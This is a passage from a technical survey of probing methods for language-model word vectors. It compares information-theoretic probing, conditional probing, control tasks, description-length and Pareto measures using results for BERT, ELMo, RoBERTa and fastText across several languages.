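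Some of these leads would shrink against a better baseline, because GloVe has no information about spelling. In part-of-speech tagging of web text, GloVe scored 83.9%, ELMo's bottom layer 89.7% and ELMo's best layer 95.6%. Since the bottom layer depends only on spelling, about half of ELMo's lead over GloVe comes from something other than context. The remaining 6 points agree reasonably well with BERT's 5-point lead over fastText in the English part of the eleven-language experiment. Neither Tenney and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested languages other than English, which is one of the languages where multilingual BERT had its clearest lead.

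### fastText as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use fastText to check what context adds. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, studied Italian phrases that repeat a noun around a preposition, such as "porta a porta" ("door to door"). They trained linear probes on vectors from four BERT-family models. An earlier study of the English pattern had used GloVe as a baseline, but Gorzoni and colleagues chose fastText because its character pieces suit a language with many inflected forms. When they reran the English data with both, the two performed quite differently.

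Their first task was to tell real examples of the construction from lookalikes, such as a score of "zero a zero" in football. fastText scored well above chance, and the contextual vectors beat it only from the middle layers upwards. The second task was to choose between three meanings: succession ("door to door"), contact ("elbow to elbow") and accumulation. The form of the noun partly indicates the meaning, since accumulation requires a plural. A fastText baseline built from the inflected noun did much better than one built from its dictionary form, and BERT beat the inflected baseline only in the highest layers.

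Gorzoni and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves without giving the margins in numbers. BERT's clearest lead appears in a third test, where the probe was trained on phrases with "a" ("to") and "su" ("on") and tested on phrases with "per" ("by") and "dopo" ("after"). BERT's accuracy approached 90% in the final layers, while the accuracy of both fastText baselines dropped. Gorzoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the higher layers encode an abstract meaning that goes beyond the individual words.

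The test is weaker than it looks because all 100 of its examples have the same meaning, succession. A probe that predicted "succession" for every unfamiliar preposition would score 100%. Ruling that out would require examples of the other meanings with new prepositions.

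## What information theory says about "encoding"

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText by estimating how many bits of information each gives about a word's label. They used the same mathematics to derive a theorem that a sentence's contextual vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. If that is right, the claim that BERT encodes parts of speech needs a more careful definition of "encodes", and so does the complaint that an easy task understates what BERT encodes.

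### The equal-information theorem

The theorem is about mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For BERT and English parts of speech, the earlier estimates of 3.61 and 0.23 bits imply that the mutual information between the label T and the vector R is at least about 3.38 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues again assume that BERT never gives two words in context the same vector. They argue that an exact match would be an unlikely coincidence, because all possible sentences could in principle be listed one after another, but no list could contain every point in a 768-dimensional space.

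If no two sentences produce the same vectors, there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that turns a sequence of vectors back into the sentence it came from. The proof only requires that this function exists, even if the only way to compute it is to search an enormous list of sentences and their vectors.

The data-processing inequality then applies twice. With S for the sentence:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

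The first step holds because BERT computes the vectors from the sentence alone, and the second because BERT⁻¹ computes the sentence from the vectors alone. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so the middle term must equal it, which means that the vectors give as much information about the labels as the sentence does.

The proof ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers, but this probably doesn't matter. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, which allows about 10^2,292 different inputs, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers can take about 10^7,398 different values. Every input could therefore have its own vector, although this doesn't prove that each one does.

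In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a decoder-only transformer, a GPT-style model that reads from left to right, has zero probability of giving any two different texts the same final vector when its starting weights are random. This remains true after ordinary training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in several models and found no pair with the same final vector.

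Nikolaou and colleagues then used the vectors to recover the text. Their algorithm works one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until one produces a matching vector. On GPT-2 it recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt.

The proof doesn't cover BERT, which also reads from right to left. The result for GPT-style models is that the whole sequence of vectors identifies the sentence, but the vector of an early word doesn't. For example, the vector for "blind" in "greed can blind love" depends only on "greed can blind".

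### What a perfect probe would measure

The theorem holds for any system that gives every sentence different vectors, even if it has learned nothing, and the proof for GPT-style models covers untrained networks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which all possible sentences are numbered and each is represented by its number. The number for "love is blind" has the same mutual information with the sentence's parts of speech as BERT's vectors do, yet nobody could work out the grammar from the number without looking up the sentence.

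So if researchers had perfect probes, they would measure the same mutual information for a trained model, an untrained one and a list of serial numbers. The gain over word identity would also be the same for all three:

gain = I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

W is the word type. No term in this formula refers to a model. The gain is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a label once the word is known, averaged over all words. It would be high in a language with many words like "love" and low in one where each word has only one part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe gives insights about the language, not the vectors. On this reading, their gains in eleven languages, including Turkish and Korean, are imperfect estimates of how much parts of speech depend on context in each language.

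The theorem also affects the critique that part-of-speech labelling is too easy a task and so understates what BERT encodes. This critique makes sense only if "encodes" refers to what a probe can easily extract. If it refers to total information, BERT encodes whatever the sentence contains, and no experiment is needed to show that. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and urge others to define ease of extraction rigorously, but don't attempt it themselves. They warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

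They also say that the theorem casts doubt on whether probing makes sense as a science. Hewitt and colleagues take it as a sign that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Their response is more convincing, because people probe BERT to find out what it does for the systems that use its vectors, and they can't learn that from a measure that gives BERT the same score as serial numbers. Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped prove the theorem, call it rather unintuitive in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) and propose a different measure.

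### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already developed a suitable definition, which they explain with encrypted messages. Suppose someone intercepts a company's encrypted emails and wants to sort them by topic. With unlimited computing power they could decrypt the emails, so in Shannon's theory the encrypted versions contain as much information about their topics as the originals. But an ordinary text classifier would learn almost nothing from them. Decrypting the emails makes their topics much easier to predict, even though it adds no Shannon information.

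The definition of usable information starts with a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average penalty that any of its members can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R)

f(T | R) is the probability that the probe f gives to the correct label after receiving the vector. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best prediction that the family can make without a vector:

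I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller family, the inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. A language model can therefore make a sentence's grammar more usable even though it can't add information to the sentence.

Usable information also changes what counts as error in a probe. In the eleven-language experiment, any shortfall from a perfect probe was an error of unknown size. With a linear family of probes, the target is the best linear probe, which training can approach with enough data. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that are tighter for simpler families.

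The disadvantage is that every result depends on the choice of family. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example using a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When the labels for each square were "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe on the model's vectors was right 74.5% of the time and a nonlinear probe 89.2%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, the linear probe reached 98.6%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but a linear probe has trouble doing so.

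Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, and they use linear probes without claiming that these are the right choice. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, suggest giving the probe the same form as a component of the model, so as to measure what that component could extract. They chose the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. By their estimate, an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree. An attention-head probe could extract 28.0 of these from BERT's best layer and 25.5 from RoBERTa's, but much less from an untrained network. By the equal-information theorem all three networks have the same total, so the difference is entirely in what the probe can use. (BERT's own attention heads didn't closely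 follow the trees, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses this information.)

Pimentel and Cotterell limit the data instead of the probe. They measure the information that a probe can extract after training on a given number of examples, which can be negative if the vectors make the probe's predictions worse. They trained probes on anywhere from one example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English, probes on random word-type vectors needed far more examples than probes on fastText, but slowly approached the same amount of information. With very few examples for arc labelling, using vectors from BERT and its relatives gave worse results than using no vector, because a probe with so many inputs easily overfits.

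Pimentel and Cotterell used these learning curves to dispute a claim Pimentel had made a year earlier in *Pareto Probing*, that researchers need harder tasks than part-of-speech labelling. They argue that the task is hard enough when examples are scarce, and that it looks too easy only because the usual measures are too crude. The English results give this argument some support, since the curves separate the models. But outside English, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText at the data sizes they tested, so a better measure didn't reveal a large advantage.

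### Why subtracting a baseline can mislead

Even with a fixed probe family, subtracting a baseline's score from a contextual vector's score can understate what the vector adds. If the vector has lost information that the baseline contains, the loss lowers the difference, even if the vector also contains new information.

In a made-up example, a lookup table correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 words in a test, and a contextual vector gives the correct part of speech for the other 100 but is blank for the 900. For the blanks, a probe can only guess the most common label, which we'll suppose is right 250 times.

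| Input to the probe | Correct among the 900 | Correct among the 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Peculiar vector | 250 | 100 | 35% |
| Both together | 900 | 100 | 100% |

The vector contains exactly what the lookup table lacks, but subtraction gives 35 − 90 = −55 points, which suggests that the vector is nearly useless for parts of speech. A probe that receives both the vector and the word's identity can follow the vector when it isn't blank and otherwise rely on the identity, which adds 10 points to the baseline.

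No real model produces such vectors, but a milder version of the problem is common. A deep layer may contain a lot of information about the context while making the word's identity harder for a linear probe to read. Subtraction handles this badly because it combines the context that the layer adds with the word identity that it loses. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may rely mainly on word identity.

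The problem would disappear with perfect probes, because they could recover the word from the contextual vector and receiving it separately would not help them. Pimentel and colleagues could therefore define the gain as the information that context adds and still measure it by subtraction.

### Conditional probing, step by step

Hewitt and colleagues give the probe the baseline as well, so that the contextual vector only has to supply what is missing. Their method, conditional probing, works as follows:

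1. Choose a probe family, a baseline vector B and a contextual vector R.
2. Train one probe on B and R joined end to end.
3. Train another probe on B joined to a string of zeros as long as R.
4. Measure both probes' average penalties on new words, and subtract the penalty with R from the penalty with zeros.

The zeros contain no information and only keep the two probes the same size. The result is an estimate of conditional usable information:

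I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In theory this can't be negative, because a probe can ignore R by setting the weights on R to zero. In practice, overfitting or chance can make it slightly negative.

They tried the method on English with linear probes, using each model's bottom layer as the baseline. The tasks included part-of-speech labelling, named entities, the sentiment of a sentence and the relation between a word and its head. The probe for relations received only the dependent word's vector, which makes the task harder than arc labelling. The results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits, were:

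| Task | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Earlier studies had found more syntax in layer 1 than in layer 2. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that this might be partly because a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1. They were largely right about parts of speech, where conditioning on the bottom layer cuts the difference between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For dependency relations, the difference falls only from 0.18 bits to 0.13, so most of layer 1's lead has some other cause.

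The pattern is easier to see in RoBERTa because it has twelve contextual layers. The table below compares the best layer for each task with the last layer, using values calculated from the penalties that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Task | Best layer, subtraction | Last layer, subtraction | Lost | Best layer, conditional | Last layer, conditional | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 20% | 0.227 | 0.219 | 4% |
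| Dependency relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 14% | 0.873 | 0.784 | 10% |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 11% | 0.228 | 0.206 | 10% |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 67% | 0.188 | 0.076 | 60% |

Part-of-speech information measured by subtraction peaks in layer 4 and is a fifth lower by layer 12. When measured by conditional probing, it stays between 0.225 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 10 and drops only slightly after that. Most of the apparent decline is therefore a loss of usable word identity. Liu and colleagues measured a drop in BERT's part-of-speech accuracy between layers 8 and 12, which may have the same cause, though Hewitt and colleagues didn't test BERT.

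Conditioning on the baseline narrows the already small gap between layers 4 and 12 for parts of speech. Without the baseline, a probe on layer 4 labels 97.6% of words correctly and a probe on layer 12 labels 96.9%. With it, the scores are 97.7% and 97.5%. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning makes hardly any difference, and some of that difference is noise. At layer 4, for example, adding the baseline raised the penalty for sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, although extra information can't make the best possible probe worse.

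### What a conditional gain leaves open

Conditional probing partly answers the objection that these tasks are too easy, because words that the baseline already labels correctly no longer obscure what context adds. RoBERTa's bottom layer leaves 0.335 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, and the best contextual layer removes about two-thirds of it. But context can still add only a little information on this task. The conditional gain for dependency relations is nearly four times as large, at 0.873 bits, so models can differ more on that task.

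A conditional gain includes everything useful that the baseline lacks, even the identity of the previous word, so it doesn't necessarily reflect grammatical analysis either. A vector for "love" that merely recorded a preceding "the" would help the probe choose "noun". Tenney and colleagues found that one neighbour on each side accounted for most of ELMo's advantage across their tasks. An experimenter could include the neighbouring words in the baseline to measure what a model adds beyond them. Garg recommends a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single one is clearly right.

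Garg also argues that a gain should be compared with the largest gain possible, as well as with a baseline. In one experiment, Garg trained a transformer to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested it on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity. The conditional gain, measured as a share of the variance in the target, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model's vectors supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases. Without that comparison, the vectors would have seemed to become much worse.

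The same problem would arise in comparing languages. Based on the label counts, the uncertainty that remains once a word is known is 0.08 bits in Turkish and 0.26 bits in English. If those counts were exact, a conditional gain of 0.07 bits would be nearly everything that context could add in Turkish, but only about a quarter of what it could add in English.

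## Limiting the probe: accuracy against complexity

Conditional probing still requires choosing a family of probes. The larger the probe, the harder it is to tell how much of its accuracy comes from information in the vectors and how much from what it learned from the treebank. Researchers have responded by restricting the probe or by measuring how much it had to learn.

### Random labels as a control

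To test what a probe can learn without grammar, Hewitt and Liang built a control task for each linguistic task, with the same possible labels but no linguistic content. In the part-of-speech version, they gave each word type a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, and made each tag about as common as in the real data. If "love" gets the tag "determiner", that is the correct answer in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag from the training examples, so it can only guess on words that weren't in the training data.

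Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang argue that a high part-of-speech score is better evidence about the vectors when selectivity is also high, because the probe is then poor at memorising arbitrary labels. They trained probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, using newspaper text with 45 tags:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
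|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 learned parameters, and the network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 1.07 million. The extra capacity raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so comparing the probes only on real tags would miss the much larger gain on random tags.

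Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences and adding a well-chosen penalty on large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't make the networks more selective on parts of speech.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The rank-10 linear probe reduces ELMo's vector to ten numbers before it computes its scores, so it has almost the same number of weights as the 10-unit network. The main difference is that the network sets any negative values among the ten to zero. Yet the network scored 80.6% on the control task, while the linear probe scored only 64.0%.

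Hewitt and Liang also looked at the mistakes. The large network was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, where the annotators had chosen the singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurals and of names in the vector into a distinction that ELMo may not make itself.

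In the control task for finding a word's head, each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The one-hidden-layer network found 92.3% of the real heads, against 89.0% for a simpler probe that compares two vectors through a single weight matrix. But the network scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may still prefer the network, because the simpler probe may be unable to extract some of the information about syntax trees.

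### ELMo's two layers

The same linear probe gave these results on ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained encoder. The control scores can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained encoder | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Probes are hardly more accurate on ELMo's layer 2 than on an untrained encoder, and a probe with one hidden layer was slightly less accurate on layer 2, at 97.0% against 97.1%. But probes memorise words much less easily from layer 2 than from the untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on layer 2 must rely more on something that ELMo learned.

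Selectivity is a reasonable way to compare a trained network with an untrained one, but it is less useful for ranking the two trained layers. Layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than layer 1's only because its control score is 6.0 points lower, and its score on real tags is also 0.6 points lower. A layer could raise its selectivity just by encoding less about word identity. Conditional probing corrects for that, and it still put layer 1 slightly ahead on parts of speech.

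### Is memorising a fault?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and vectors that encode the property. They want to estimate the total information the vectors contain about the property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

They also object to the control task itself. It removes ambiguity, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, and a lookup table with no learned weights is the best possible solution. The table's accuracy on the control task is

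1 − (share of test words that are new) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag)

If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of them, a lookup table would get about 97.5% on the control task. The same table gets about 92% of real tags right in newspaper text, so its selectivity would be about −5.5 points. This negative score correctly identifies the table as a system that only memorises, which is the control task's purpose.

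A further objection is that memorisation is part of knowing a language. English speakers have to learn many facts word by word, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why a researcher should prefer probes that are bad at this. The answer depends on whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. The usual class of "dog" is knowledge in the model if the model stored it while learning to predict text, but not if the probe picked it up from the treebank. The control task is meant to detect memorising by the probe.

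The objection is stronger for properties that are nearly the same as word identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports selectivity for linear probes on Russian words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. Across the layers, selectivity ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for a word's inflection, but only from 0.01 to 0.20 for its dictionary form. A vector that makes the dictionary form easy to find probably also makes arbitrary labels easy to memorise, so low selectivity here is weak evidence that the information is missing.

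Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the mistakes on names like "Environmental Systems Co." They argue that the larger network is less likely to mislead anyone about what ELMo encodes because it makes fewer mistakes overall. But Hewitt and Liang were worried about distinctions that the probe constructs for itself, and a probe that does this successfully also scores higher, so accuracy can't settle the disagreement. Measuring what is easy to extract requires limiting the probe or penalizing its size.

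### Counting the cost in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes penalizing a probe for its complexity. In the paper's setup, Alice has a treebank's vectors and labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, because a label that the probe predicts with high probability takes few bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

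One version, the online code, never sends the probe's weights:

1. Alice sends the labels of the first 0.1% of the words without compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to compress the next block, which roughly doubles the data sent.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

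*t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | vector)

where *t* is the number of words in the first block, *K* is the number of possible tags, and the sum runs over all later words, each predicted by the probe trained on the blocks before it. A probe that learns quickly from a few examples gives a short code. In the other version, the variational code, Alice pays for the weights directly. Training then removes hidden units that don't save more bits than they cost.

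Voita and Titov tested ELMo on the same kind of newspaper data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The lengths below are variational code lengths, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real tags | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word only) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
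| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Training removed unnecessary units from the probes, leaving 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers of the probe for real tags, and 214 and 137 in the probe for random tags. Layer 0 accuracy was higher on the random tags at eight of ten probe sizes, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

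Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong in those eight cases. That judgment is a little harsh, because a word fully determines its random tag but doesn't always determine its part of speech. Accuracy measures how well the trained probe predicts the labels, while code length also reflects how simple the rule is.

Code length also makes a trained ELMo look somewhat more different from an untrained one than accuracy does. In a second experiment with more text, probes on the trained first layer scored 97.8% with a code of 209,000 bits, and probes on random layers scored 95.7% with a code of 273,000 bits. The code for the word-only layer was 483,000 bits, so random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors achieved about three-quarters of the trained layer's reduction in code length. By the online code, their share was about 62%.

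A description length also depends on how many bits the code assigns to the probe's weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that the variational code needs a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and that changing the prior can change which probe looks simple. The online code needs no such prior, but its length still depends on the training procedure.

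### Trading accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues therefore train probes at many levels of complexity instead of picking one. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes it in one number.

Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and three probes have these invented scores:

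| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 60% |
| B | 0.50 | 90% |
| C | 0.75 | 85% |

B is both simpler and more accurate than C, so C does not affect the hypervolume. With complexity between 0.25 and 0.50, the best accuracy is 60%, and above that it is 90%. The hypervolume is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.60. If a probe on another set of vectors reached 90% at complexity 0.25, the hypervolume for those vectors would be at least 0.675, even though the best accuracy is the same.

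For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity in two ways. Both use the singular values of the weight table *W*, which describe how strongly *W* stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. A rank-3 probe, for example, can use only three directions in a vector of 768 numbers. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it also grows with the size of the weights. Training minimises

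−Σ log *p*(correct label) + λ × (nuclear norm of *W*)

and a larger λ forces a simpler probe. Since the nuclear norm has no upper limit, they cut it off at 400 and rescale it.

Their third measure works for neural networks of any shape. They shuffle the labels among all the words in the training set, train the network on the result, and use its accuracy on those same words as its complexity. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of "love" can have different labels, so a lookup table can't learn them all. A network given word-type vectors can't either, whatever its size, because it gets the same input for every "love". The measure therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and tends to make probes on word-type vectors look simple.

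When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes had their best part-of-speech accuracy with one-hot vectors in all five languages, ahead of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which is easiest to read from a one-hot vector. Another likely reason is that their one-hot probe learns a vector for each word during training and can store the word's usual label there without increasing the measured complexity, which counts only *W*.

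"Pareto Probing" recommends reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity, because judging by simplicity alone would make one-hot vectors appear to encode more grammar than BERT, while probing for accuracy alone would be no different from building a good tagger. It advises against publishing hypervolumes without the curve.

### Hypervolumes for the two simple tasks

Each cell in the tables below gives the hypervolume for multilingual BERT, followed by the one for fastText. The scales differ between columns, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

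Part-of-speech labelling:

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

Arc labelling:

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
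|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| English | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| Finnish | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Marathi | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Turkish | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

For parts of speech, whether BERT or fastText does better often depends on the measure of complexity. In Finnish, fastText leads BERT by 0.90 to 0.86 on the nuclear norm, trails by 0.78 to 0.80 on rank, and ties on shuffled labels. The winner also changes with the measure in Basque. In Marathi, BERT leads on both linear measures but loses clearly on shuffled labels, perhaps because a network can easily memorise 3,000 labels when each occurrence of a word has its own BERT vector. Only English and Turkish have the same winner on every measure, BERT in English and fastText in Turkish.

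Pimentel and colleagues base their most striking claim about parts of speech on the nuclear norm as the measure of probe complexity. They report that fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can be true only of the two taken together, because one-hot vectors alone have slightly smaller hypervolumes than BERT in all three languages. If they had measured complexity by rank instead, BERT would have come out ahead of fastText in Basque and Finnish.

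The results are more consistent for arc labels. BERT always does at least as well as fastText on all three measures, although the two tie in Finnish on the nuclear norm and in Marathi on shuffled labels. BERT's lead is between 0.11 and 0.15 in English but only between 0.01 and 0.04 in Turkish. Like the accuracies in the eleven-language experiment, these results count against the claim that arc labelling hides what contextual vectors encode, at least in English.

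As further evidence that both tasks are too easy, Pimentel and colleagues point out that small networks did about as well on them as large ones. On dependency parsing, by contrast, linear probes fell behind. But network size would also make little difference if the vectors made the labels very easy to extract, which is a more favourable interpretation.

### Changing the coordinates

Unlike rank, the nuclear norm has the weakness of depending on the scale of the model's vectors. Doubling every number in BERT's vectors would let a probe make the same predictions with weights half as large. The probe's nuclear norm would halve, even though the vectors contained no new information, while its rank would stay the same. The English results for RoBERTa suggest that this may matter in practice. On arc labels, RoBERTa scores 0.79 and BERT 0.87 by the nuclear norm, but both score 0.85 by rank.

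Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turn this concern into a rule for choosing probes. They prove that if two models give identical output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible affine map, which is a reversible mixing and rescaling of the coordinates plus a constant shift. A fair family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions after any such change. They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional space of functions. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions, and linear probes are the case of degree 1.

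This is a better reason than habit for using linear probes, but it also applies to degree-2 probes, which can multiply pairs of numbers from the vector. On a test of agreement between words, a simple degree-2 probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than linear ones in AUROC, the chance (here in percent) that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The theorem isn't much of an argument against small neural networks either. A network with ten hidden units can also absorb a change of coordinates into its first layer. It fails only the definition of shallowness, because the sum of two such networks may need twenty units. The proof about equivalent models covers only the final layer, whereas most probing studies look at every layer.

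### Control tasks in recent work

Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them to other shortcuts. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, track parts of speech and eleven other properties through the training of two Pythia models, measuring selectivity instead of accuracy. For properties of word sequences, they assign random labels to pairs or triples of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because a probe could succeed there just by recognising the position. By contrast, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks don't suit its setting and relies on a single linear layer to keep memorisation low.

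Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and tested seven models, using a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units. Selectivity was low in early layers and peaked in deeper ones, which fits the ELMo results. Across the models, selectivity at the best layer ranged from 30.9 to 43.1 points in isiXhosa, from 16.4 to 23.6 in Swahili, and from −0.8 to 7.6 in Igbo. They attribute the low Igbo scores to the small amount of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data.

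Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing results across languages, where differences may reflect vocabulary as much as the models. In isiXhosa, a written word often combines several grammatical elements, so a test text probably contains many forms that the probe has never seen. The probe cannot predict the random labels of these forms, which lowers the control score and raises selectivity. AfriBERTa's results support this suspicion. Its training data included Swahili, Hausa and Igbo but not isiXhosa, yet its selectivity was highest in isiXhosa, at 30.9 points, against 18.8 in Swahili and −0.8 in Igbo.

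Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, apply a control task to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. The list here has 131,072 numbers, each intended to stand for something a person can interpret. Using vectors from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B, their probe labelled 88% of English words correctly, with an average F1 of 0.78 across the parts of speech. On random labels, its accuracy was 54% and its F1 was 0.42. (One sentence in the paper gives the first F1 as 0.97, but the table has 0.78, which also fits the gap the paper reports.)

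Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point difference in accuracy that word identity plays a minor role, but their own baseline makes this doubtful. A probe on the model's input vectors, which are the same wherever a word piece occurs, also reached 88% and 0.78. The control task shows that the probe did more than memorise a separate tag for each word. But input vectors for nouns tend to resemble one another, so a probe can learn what nouns have in common without using the rest of the sentence. A probe on the original layer-30 vectors reached 92%, so it gained at most about 4 points over the word alone.

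## Taking away what memorisation can solve

Another way to deal with memorisation is to change the probe's data instead of the probe itself. If few test words appear in the training data with the right label, a probe that has only memorised words will do badly, however large it is. The simplest way to reduce this overlap is to train the probe on fewer examples.

### Giving the probe less to learn from

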